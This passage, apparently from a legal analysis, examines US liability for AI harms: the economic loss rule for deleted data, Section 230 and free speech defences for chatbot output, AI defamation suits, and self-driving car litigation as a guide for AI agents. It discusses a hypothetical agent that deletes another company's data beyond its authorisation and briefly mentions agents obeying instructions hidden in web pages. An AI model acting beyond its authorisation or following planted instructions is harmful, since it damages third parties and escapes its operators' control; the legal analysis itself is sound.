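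Destroyed data is a harder case because courts disagree about whether data is property that can suffer physical damage. Most of the decisions interpret insurance policies, so they are only an indirect guide to tort law. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that a computer system's loss of programming counted as physical damage. A California appeals court decided in 2003 that a company had suffered no "direct physical loss" when its database crashed and lost its contents. A plaintiff can argue that deleting a file changes the physical state of a disk, though the defendant can answer that the disk works as well as before.

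Suppose the victim in the cloud-agent hypothetical loses $3 million in sales on top of the $10 million of data, and its customers lose another $5 million while its service is down. If the court treats the data as damaged property, the victim can claim $13 million, because lost sales that follow from property damage are usually recoverable. The customers get nothing, because nobody damaged their property. If the court treats the data as a financial asset, the victim may also recover nothing in negligence, however careless the developer was.

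There are several ways around the rule:

- **A special relationship.** In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant in California could sue a building contractor whose delays had cost it business, although its landlord had hired the contractor. The contractor knew exactly whom a delay would hurt. An AI developer usually doesn't know which stranger its agent will harm, so this exception fits poorly.
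- **An independent duty.** Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that employees could sue an employer over stolen personal data because it had collected the data and had to store it safely. An agent's victim has normally given the developer nothing to look after.
- **A different claim.** The rule mainly limits negligence and products liability. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a damaged system or data sue for compensation, but the plaintiff must then prove a knowing violation.

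For a business whose data a cloud agent has deleted, negligence is easier to prove than a violation of the computer crime law, but it may not cover the loss. The computer crime law does cover it, but requires knowledge that perhaps nobody had. The business's best chance is to persuade the court that data is property. Courts may become more willing to accept this as businesses hold less of value in physical form, but forecasters should treat the question as open in most states. People physically injured by an agent don't face this obstacle, so the first large negligence verdict over an autonomous agent is more likely to involve a hospital or a vehicle than a deleted database.

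## Platform immunity and free speech defences

A developer can carelessly cause a foreseeable harm and still owe nothing if another law blocks the claim. American technology companies rely mainly on two such laws. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The First Amendment protects speech from government restrictions, and courts treat damages awards as restrictions. The two defences are hard to combine when an AI model wrote the content, because the developer has to argue under Section 230 that the content came from someone else, but its free speech defence is strongest if the content is its own expression.

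### What Section 230 covers

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it screened its message boards. A competitor that screened nothing had escaped liability. Congress wanted services to moderate without that risk, so it provided that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". A content provider is any person or entity responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

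Courts turned this into a three-part test. Section 230 blocks a claim if:

1. the defendant provides or uses an online service;
2. the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information; and
3. someone else provided that information.

A chatbot developer easily meets the first condition, so the disputes are about the other two. Judges must examine each claim separately, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, explained in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A claim fails if it rests on a duty to monitor other people's content. A family could therefore lose a claim about what strangers posted but keep one about a missing age check.

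### From Zeran to TikTok

The leading early case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), gave companies very broad protection. Someone had posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had included Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and sued the company for negligence, complaining that it was slow to take the posts down. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked his claim because the statute protected the company's decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content, even after Zeran had told the company that the posts were false. Most other courts followed this ruling.

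The Ninth Circuit set an important limit in 2008. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The court held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had written the questions and made users answer them, so Section 230 did not cover the allegedly discriminatory answers. It did cover whatever users chose to type into an open comment box. (The site won in the end, because the court decided four years later that housing discrimination law did not apply to the choice of a flatmate.)

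In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a car that left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents alleged that users believed the app rewarded high speeds. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it concerned a manufacturer's duty to design a safe product. Snap could have removed the filter without checking users' messages. Most plaintiffs suing over app design now rely on this decision.

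The Supreme Court could have interpreted Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos, but it decided the case without doing so. At the argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics, and said that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and "is not protected", according to AI Business' *The US Supreme Court, Google and the Future of Free Speech*. The remark has no legal force, and Gorsuch made it while working towards a question about recommendations, but forecasters can treat it as a hint of how one conservative justice might vote.

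A year later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court reduced the protection for recommendations. TikTok's feed had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of the "Blackout Challenge", and she died imitating it. The court reasoned that a platform's choices about what to show people are its own speech, so Section 230 did not apply. Two other appeals courts had protected recommendations in 2019, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) recounts. The *Anderson* reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Zeran*, which protected such choices. AI developers have reason to worry whichever view prevails, because a sentence their system writes is much more clearly their own speech than a ranking of other people's videos.

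### The social media cases

Judges in the social media litigation have mostly accepted the defence for some claims and rejected it for others. In the federal cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 blocked claims about features through which Meta publishes users' content, but she let other claims continue. She called the statute "a fairly significant limitation" on the claims by states and school districts. Massachusetts' highest court was less sympathetic to Meta and let the state's suit over Instagram's design proceed in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

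Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that, after losing the Los Angeles addiction trial, Meta argued that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. Meta can repeat the argument in its pending appeal. The argument has some force, because an endless feed could not addict anyone without content.

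Meta also tried to appeal Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before any trial, but in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear the appeal. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company the right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses on this point must wait for a final judgment before appealing. The court also declined to postpone the states' trial against Meta, which Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) says was due to begin that week.

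Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt's *section 230* page that the ruling removes the statute's most valuable benefit, ending bad cases cheaply. He quotes the *Roommates.com* opinion, which told judges to resolve close cases in favour of immunity so that websites would not face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". He somewhat overstates the change, because trial judges can still dismiss a suit at the start under Section 230, and another appeals court had ruled the same way in 2016. But a developer that loses a motion to dismiss in a western federal court now faces years of document requests and perhaps a trial before it can appeal. That makes an early settlement more attractive even to a developer with a good Section 230 argument.

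### Rulings on generative AI

The clearest rulings on generative AI concern fraudulent advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who lost money on a Chinese penny stock alleged that scammers had promoted it using a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's suggestion into finished text and images. In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that although the scammers had supplied the inspiration, "that language is still the creation of Meta".

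On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithm had spread advertisements that the scammers had written themselves. The two rulings come close to a controlled comparison because the judge, the company and the type of fraud were the same, and the main difference was whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written part of the advertisements.

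The investors' success lasted less than three months. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because a federal securities law bars this kind of fraud claim under state law, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements, and that argument brought their case within the securities law. Another judge soon dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. The steps of a lawsuit are therefore not independent for forecasting purposes, because an argument that succeeds at one step can cause the case to fail at a later one.

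*Bouck* is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. According to Crowell & Moring's survey, neither it nor a similar 2024 decision, *Forrest v. Meta*, set a fixed rule for how much AI writing it takes for a platform to lose its protection. The same federal court held in *Ryan v. X* (2024) that a platform keeps its protection if it uses AI to moderate users' posts. Judges have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 on a motion to dismiss, according to *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) from Munger, Tolles & Olson, a firm that represents technology companies. One expert told Fortune (2025) that the statute "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content. This is probably right for most chatbot answers, but it is too simple for cases where the content comes partly from users and partly from AI.

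### Applying the test to AI systems

If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person, the developer could argue that the model is a neutral tool, which works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, who criticise *Bouck*, make this argument for advertising tools. The developer could also argue that the model only remixes text that other people wrote. An article in the Daily Journal argues that this second defence should fail if the false claim did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it.

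A writer for the magazine Reason concludes that the chatbot itself is the content provider. But the statute's definition covers only a "person or entity", so a court would more likely give that role to the company that runs the chatbot. Either way, the developer would struggle to show that someone else wrote the sentence. The neutral tool argument is much stronger when the user supplies the unlawful part. If someone types "my neighbour steals parcels" and asks for a polite letter saying so, the accusation comes from the user and the chatbot only improves the wording.

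A summary of other people's web pages is harder to classify. Under *Zeran*, a service can alter content and keep its immunity, and editors have always shortened what they publish. If a newspaper falsely calls a man a thief and an AI summary faithfully repeats it, the newspaper supplied everything that makes the statement unlawful. But if the summary merges two men who share a name, the developer's model introduced the error. Crowell & Moring warn that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content. To apply the *Roommates.com* test properly, a judge would have to compare the summary with its sources, which usually requires more evidence than a complaint contains.

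On services such as Character.AI, a user can write a character's name, description and greeting, and the company's model then writes the replies. The company's best precedent is *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit protected a dating site from liability for a fake profile of an actress that someone had posted, even though the profile consisted partly of answers to the site's questionnaire. If a user designs a character to encourage self-harm, the company can argue that the harmful idea was the user's. The victim can answer that the model's replies caused the harm and that Section 230 treats anyone partly responsible for content as its provider. A sensible court might protect the company for hosting the description but not for the model's replies. Character Technologies didn't raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, perhaps because its lawyers expected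 this result.

The statute seems not to cover an agent's actions at all, because someone whose files an agent deleted isn't complaining about anything the developer published. The developer's best argument for immunity arises when an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. In that case the harmful information did come from someone else, and a duty to screen web pages for such instructions looks like a duty to monitor other people's content.

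*Lemmon* suggests an answer, because the developer could have limited what the agent was able to do, whatever it had read, just as Snap could have removed its speed filter without reading any messages. The plaintiff's lawyer should therefore base the claim on the developer's failure to limit the agent's actions and say as little as possible about its failure to screen what the agent read. Two plaintiffs with identical losses could get different results because one lawyer wrote a better complaint.

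### What Garcia left open about chatbot speech

A broad free speech defence would help developers more than Section 230, since it would cover content they admit to creating. Calvert (2026) argues in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims will fail unless they meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement, which requires speech to be intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. This probably overstates the protection, because defamation and fraud are separate exceptions and courts sometimes allow claims over instructions for crimes. But the prospect of such broad protection explains why defendants have fought so hard over whether a chatbot's words are speech.

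In *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to rely on its users' right to receive information, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She did not hold that the output was unprotected, and the case settled before she could return to the question.

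Goldman finds this absurd, since stringing words together is what speech means. He thinks the harder question is who the speaker is, and that the company avoided it by relying on its listeners' right to receive speech. This had an advantage, because claiming the words as its own would make the company easier to sue for defamation and weaken any later Section 230 defence. But it left the company defending a boy's right to receive messages that allegedly led to his death.

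Goldman also objects that an app's design is itself expression, and that a missing age check can't be a defect if the Constitution forbids the government from requiring one. The second point has weakened since he wrote, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with sexual material.

The better argument for listeners' rights concerns censorship. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in *Garcia*, warns that without constitutional protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also urged the court to recognise AI output as expressive, and Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, prefers protecting it to letting officials decide what a model may output. These are strong reasons to strike down a law against political answers, but weaker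 reasons to reject a claim that a company negligently let its program encourage a child to kill himself, because a court can allow that claim without restricting anyone's opinions.

Several exceptions to the First Amendment depend on what the speaker intended or knew, but nobody at the developer knows about most of the sentences its model writes. If courts gave chatbot output full protection and looked for human intent behind each sentence, they would usually find none, and a chatbot's threat or incitement would receive more protection than the same words from a person. Appeals courts seem more likely to accept that much chatbot output is speech but allow some claims on narrower grounds, such as a design choice unrelated to any message or the company's failure to act on a known danger.

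### The Florida State University suits

The suits over the 2025 campus shooting may produce the next ruling on these points. One victim's widow argues, in response to OpenAI's free speech defence, that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her lawyers also argue that Section 230 should not apply, as Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* reports.

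She describes the case as being about conduct, which may not persuade the judge because ChatGPT contributed only words to the shooting. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill.

The closest precedent for the widow's case is *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. Still, if the gunman revealed his plan in the chat, ChatGPT's later answers would resemble an accomplice's help, which the First Amendment does not protect.

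### Defamation by AI

Plaintiffs in defamation suits cannot avoid the content of the output by focusing on the system's design, because their case depends on a false statement. They must show that the defendant communicated a false factual statement about them to someone else and was at fault. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

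In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the first major American case to reach judgment, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Walters had also failed to prove fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no loss.

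OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, and the court did not rule on whether Section 230 or any special protection for AI applied. A plaintiff with stronger facts could easily win. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI search summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, which would be the kind of loss that Walters lacked.

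A plaintiff who has complained to the company has better evidence of fault. The activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot kept producing false claims about him after he had reported them to Meta. Meta settled in August 2025. Under *Zeran*, a website could ignore such a complaint about a user's post without becoming liable for the post. If AI output is the company's own content, a complaint puts the company on notice, just as a letter about an article puts a newspaper on notice.

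### Google's search summaries in Germany

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The Georgia judge in *Walters* had given considerable weight to a similar argument, but the only reader in that case was a journalist who did check the answer, which most people who see a search summary probably don't do.

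Like American law, European law protects services that host other people's content, though usually only until they learn that it is unlawful. The German court treated the summary as Google's own statement, so the protection for hosts does not cover it. An American judge could reach the same conclusion under the third part of the Section 230 test. The German decision does not bind American courts, but a plaintiff's lawyer can cite its reasoning.

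Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the feature if it holds. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. That assumes every search produces a summary. If only one in five did, the figure would be about 3,200. Most of those errors would harm nobody, but even a tiny share of harmful ones would create many possible claims. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is already suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

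### Intrusion, purchases and deleted data

Neither defence is likely to protect a developer whose agent breaks into a computer. Section 230 concerns publishing and expressly leaves federal criminal law unaffected. The developer might argue that courts have recognised computer code as speech, and that everything an agent does, including sending commands to other machines, is done by producing text. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the government may still regulate what code does when it runs. A command that wipes a stranger's disk can give the owner a right to sue even though the command is text.

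Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking statute the assistant "is a tool, not a person", as Techdirt's *negligence* page reports. The court was interpreting a different law, but its reasoning suggests that developers could not present an agent as the "other" content provider that Section 230 requires. Perplexity still benefited, because the court treated the user who sent the assistant to Amazon as the one gaining access. That helps developers whose agents follow instructions, but it doesn't settle who gains access when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter.

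Developers also have little protection from liability for purchases their agents make. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city penalise rental websites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes, because the city's rule concerned transactions and did not require the sites to check what owners had written. A customer whose agent buys the wrong machine can similarly base a claim on the transaction. The developer would have a better Section 230 argument if the agent chose correctly but the seller had lied in the listing. The First Amendment adds little protection, because contract law has always given legal effect to words such as "I accept".

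Section 230 protects some deletions. A forum that uses an agent to remove users' posts exercises the control over its own pages that *Zeran* protected, and a separate part of the statute covers removing objectionable material in good faith. In the cloud-agent hypothetical, however, neither the developer nor the business was moderating anything, so a court would probably reject this defence early.

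The free speech defence is more likely to succeed when an agent does harm by sending a message, such as the false police report alleged in one lawsuit. The Constitution doesn't protect a knowingly false report, but the developer would argue that no person knew it was false. The victim could avoid that dispute by suing over the developer's decision to let an agent contact the police without a person's approval, since that decision expressed no opinion.

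## What courts have done with self-driving cars

Lawsuits over automated driving are mostly about defects, negligence and causation, because Section 230 and free speech hardly matter when a car hits someone. These lawsuits are also the longest record of how courts treat machines that act on their own. The first well-known death involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was in 2016.

These cases depend heavily on how much a human was supposed to supervise the car. SAE, an engineering standards body, sorts automated cars into levels. In a Level 2 system such as Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible, so there is always a driver to blame after a crash. A Level 4 service, such as the robotaxis run by Google's sister company Waymo, drives within a set area with nobody supervising. Responsibility for a robotaxi crash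 generally shifts to the company that runs the car and the maker of its driving system, as Sweat (2026) tells potential clients of his injury firm in *Waymo Robotaxis in Los Angeles*.

### Blaming the human supervisor

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car to become driverless but had put an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to intervene, and she was looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed how it classified her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

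Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that the company had committed no crime. Vasquez, who was supervising the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Uber would probably have fared worse in a civil court. Because Vasquez was working for Uber at the time, the family could have tried to make the company pay for her inattention without proving anything about the software. People harmed by an AI agent could try the same claim against a company whose employee was supposed to be watching it.

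In the first trials, Tesla successfully blamed the customers driving its cars. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a woman's claim that Autopilot had steered her car into a median. Jurors said afterwards that they blamed driver distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

Micah Lee's fatal crash came to trial in Riverside, California, in 2023. Lee had died when his Tesla Model 3 left a highway, and his two passengers were badly hurt. Tesla's lawyer argued that the car could have turned so sharply only if somebody in it had moved the steering wheel (Fortune 2023). Lee had also been drinking. The jurors took four days to clear Tesla and split 9–3, so the decision was harder than Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggests when it describes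 them as having no trouble reaching it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla lost the next big case. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited itself to 45 miles an hour on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

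McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He settled with the victims separately. Tesla said the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology", according to Fortune (2025). The victims argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for and it did too little to keep them attentive.

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to trial. The owner's manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road with a stop sign. If a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot shut off, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months,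 and he often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout that day when he crashed.

Causation was the weak part of the victims' case. Their experts admitted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. McGee accepted that it was his job to notice stop signs, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom held that an injury can have more than one legal cause, and left the jury to decide whether Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

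In August 2025 the jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which made up about 82% of the $243 million Tesla owed. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. If Tesla could only have won outright or lost $243 million, refusing made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%. After two wins in 2023, Tesla may well have thought its chance of losing was that low.

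In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief on Tesla's side in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

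Business groups argue for reversal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time, and they argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they could use driver assistance, watch them with a camera, or brake for hazards outside its lane. They add that braking for those hazards could make a car stop for no reason and cause a rear-end crash.

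The point about braking is good. The other two are less convincing, because Cadillac had sold a car since 2017 with a driver-assistance system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Such features were uncommon but clearly possible.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let the widow of another Autopilot driver seek punitive damages, partly because the system met the industry standards of the time. The federal judges must apply Florida law, and the Chamber's brief relies on *Banner*.

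### Settling before the next jury

Tesla had avoided jury trials by settling even before it lost *Benavides*. It settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, the day before trial (Fortune, *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer*, 2024). It settled the Banner case days before the *Benavides* trial began in Miami in July 2025 (Sri, *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit*, 2026). Soon after the Florida verdict, it settled two more California suits (FreightWaves, *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*). In June 2026 it settled a case about a pedestrian killed by a Tesla using the more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

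In September 2026 Tesla settled over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles an hour. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading" and had let the family rely on Elon Musk's claim that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* treats the settlement as an admission that Tesla does not want a jury to hear such evidence. That may be right, but the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla paid a large sum to avoid defeat or a small one to avoid legal costs.

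### When nobody is driving

The best-known robotaxi injury happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, so no court divided the fault between the company and the missing driver. Cruise's handling of the aftermath hurt the company more. California suspended its driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not clearly told regulators that its car dragged the woman. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

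The Waymo suits show that people remain involved even when nobody drives. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued the company in 2025, alleging that a passenger had opened a robotaxi's door into her path and that the car's system for warning passengers about cyclists had failed. Waymo has no driver to blame for ignoring its manual, but it can blame the passenger. Companies that sell AI agents will similarly look for a careless user or a hacker to blame.

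### Why Tesla won some cases and lost another

The driver's inattention helped Tesla in every case, but it was the strongest defence when drivers sued over their own crashes. Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to anything, and no touchscreen warning could have protected them. They were in a similar position to the company in the cloud-agent hypothetical, whose data someone else's agent destroyed.

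Tesla was also hurt because it could have added a simple restriction. After an earlier fatal crash, federal investigators had recommended that carmakers confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not replied. The victims could point to a missing feature that would have turned the system off outside those conditions, without having to show how to build a better artificial driver. A plaintiff suing over an AI agent could similarly point to a missing permission limit.

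The defence firm WSHB identifies Tesla's marketing as the main basis for punitive damages. A Tesla video had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Nothing showed that McGee had seen it, and he said that Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase. Bloom held that this did not affect whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious, because that depends on what an average buyer would understand. Tesla's own survey in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, a share small enough that Tesla could have cited it too.

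Marketing can also lead to claims without a crash. Tesla is asking the Ninth Circuit to decertify classes of buyers who say it deceived them about "self-driving" cars. It argues that there is no proof all the buyers saw the statement at issue, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

Logged data has helped both plaintiffs and defendants. Federal investigators found that a Tesla driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot before crashing into a Texas home and killing a woman inside, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. In the Florida case, the record of McGee's strikeouts showed both that he was a bad driver and that Tesla's system had registered his misuse and let him continue. Tesla told the victims that some of the crash data did not exist. An independent researcher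 recovered it, and Bloom later penalised the company for what she called "willful" violations. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted the data, which may have contributed to the punitive award.

### Did the car drive as well as a competent human?

Courts judge products by their design, which makes a minor crash with a robotaxi expensive to litigate. If a robotaxi runs a red light and the claim is for a design defect, the victim may need experts to examine its software. Against a human driver, the victim would need only a witness, because courts judge human drivers by how they drove.

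Some scholars, including the lawyer William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, therefore propose treating the company as if it were the driver. If the car drove worse than a competent human would have in the same situation, the company would pay, as a careless driver would, and nobody would have to find the mistake in the code. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar standard for approving cars, requiring them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

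An American case came close to testing this idea. In 2018 the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors after a collision with one of its automated cars. He claimed only negligence, alleging that the car itself had driven carelessly. The company accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care, but it settled before the judge could rule on what that meant.

The choice of test could change the result in many crashes. Suppose a company's robotaxis injure 100 people over a distance in which human drivers would have injured 400:

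| Question the court asks | Injuries the company pays for |
|---|---|
| Would a competent human have avoided this crash? | 25 |
| Would a reasonable change to the software have prevented it? | 40 |
| Are the cars safer than human drivers overall? | None |

These figures are invented, but they show why companies prefer to talk about averages. A company with an excellent overall record can still have a car that drags a pedestrian, which hardly any competent driver would knowingly do. Judging the car by what a human driver would do can also be too lenient, because a machine that sees in the dark and never gets tired should perhaps avoid crashes that people can't.

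The parties will also dispute what the hypothetical human driver was doing before the emergency. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. That comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver passing a school at drop-off time might already have been going more slowly.

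For AI agents, this benchmark would often help plaintiffs. A competent administrator told to cut a cloud bill would not enter another company's system and delete its data. If an agent did so, the victim could show carelessness without calling an expert on how developers train models. The benchmark works less well for tasks that no person performs, such as when an agent coordinates hundreds of copies of itself.

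### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Judges already draw on chatbot cases when deciding self-driving car cases. Judge Bloom's order in *Benavides* cites *Garcia*, the Character.AI ruling from a month earlier, on the effect of a plaintiff's knowledge of a risk. But cars differ from AI agents in ways that affect both who wins and how much they recover.

Because car crashes injure people, the economic loss rule rarely bars the victims' claims, though it could bar a claim by a company that lost only money or data. Jurors also award large sums for deaths. Most of the $129 million in *Benavides* compensated for grief, pain and other non-financial losses, which a business can't claim when it loses its files.

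Driving is also a single task with published rules, and most jurors have done it for years, so they can judge for themselves whether a car should have stopped. They may need an expert to explain whether an AI agent should have used a password it found, and two experts may disagree about what the customer had authorised.

A federal safety regulator can investigate car crashes and press carmakers for recalls. Plaintiffs get free evidence from its investigations, and companies can say they met its standards. AI agents have no comparable regulator in the United States, so developers can't as easily defend themselves by citing official standards, but people harmed by an agent have to do more of the investigating themselves.

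Almost every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and California requires companies testing automated cars to show that they can pay $5 million, so someone can usually pay at least a modest claim. But no general rule requires a business to insure its AI agents. If a small deployer has no money, the victim has more reason to sue the developer, even on a weaker claim.

An agent's logs could be better evidence than a car's, since they may include every command it ran. But the developer, the deployer and the cloud provider may each hold part of them, and may delete them on different schedules. The car cases also show that recorded data isn't always accessible. Electrek reports that Tesla has blacked out the crash descriptions in 99.9% of its federal safety filings.

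Tesla's two trial wins in 2023 and one loss in 2025 are a poor basis for estimating how often carmakers lose in court, because Tesla chose which cases to settle and which to fight. The loss also involved a chief executive's unusually bold promises and a judge's finding that the company had withheld evidence, and another developer might have neither problem.

The jury verdicts are also a poor guide to cases about AI agents, because all three concerned Level 2 cars, whose drivers had promised to pay attention, while the point of an AI agent is that nobody has to watch each step. The Uber and Cruise cases are closer to that situation, but both companies settled. With no human in McGee's position, a jury would have to assign his two-thirds of the blame elsewhere, perhaps to the developer or to the business that deployed the agent.

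## Dividing liability among developer, deployer, user and victim

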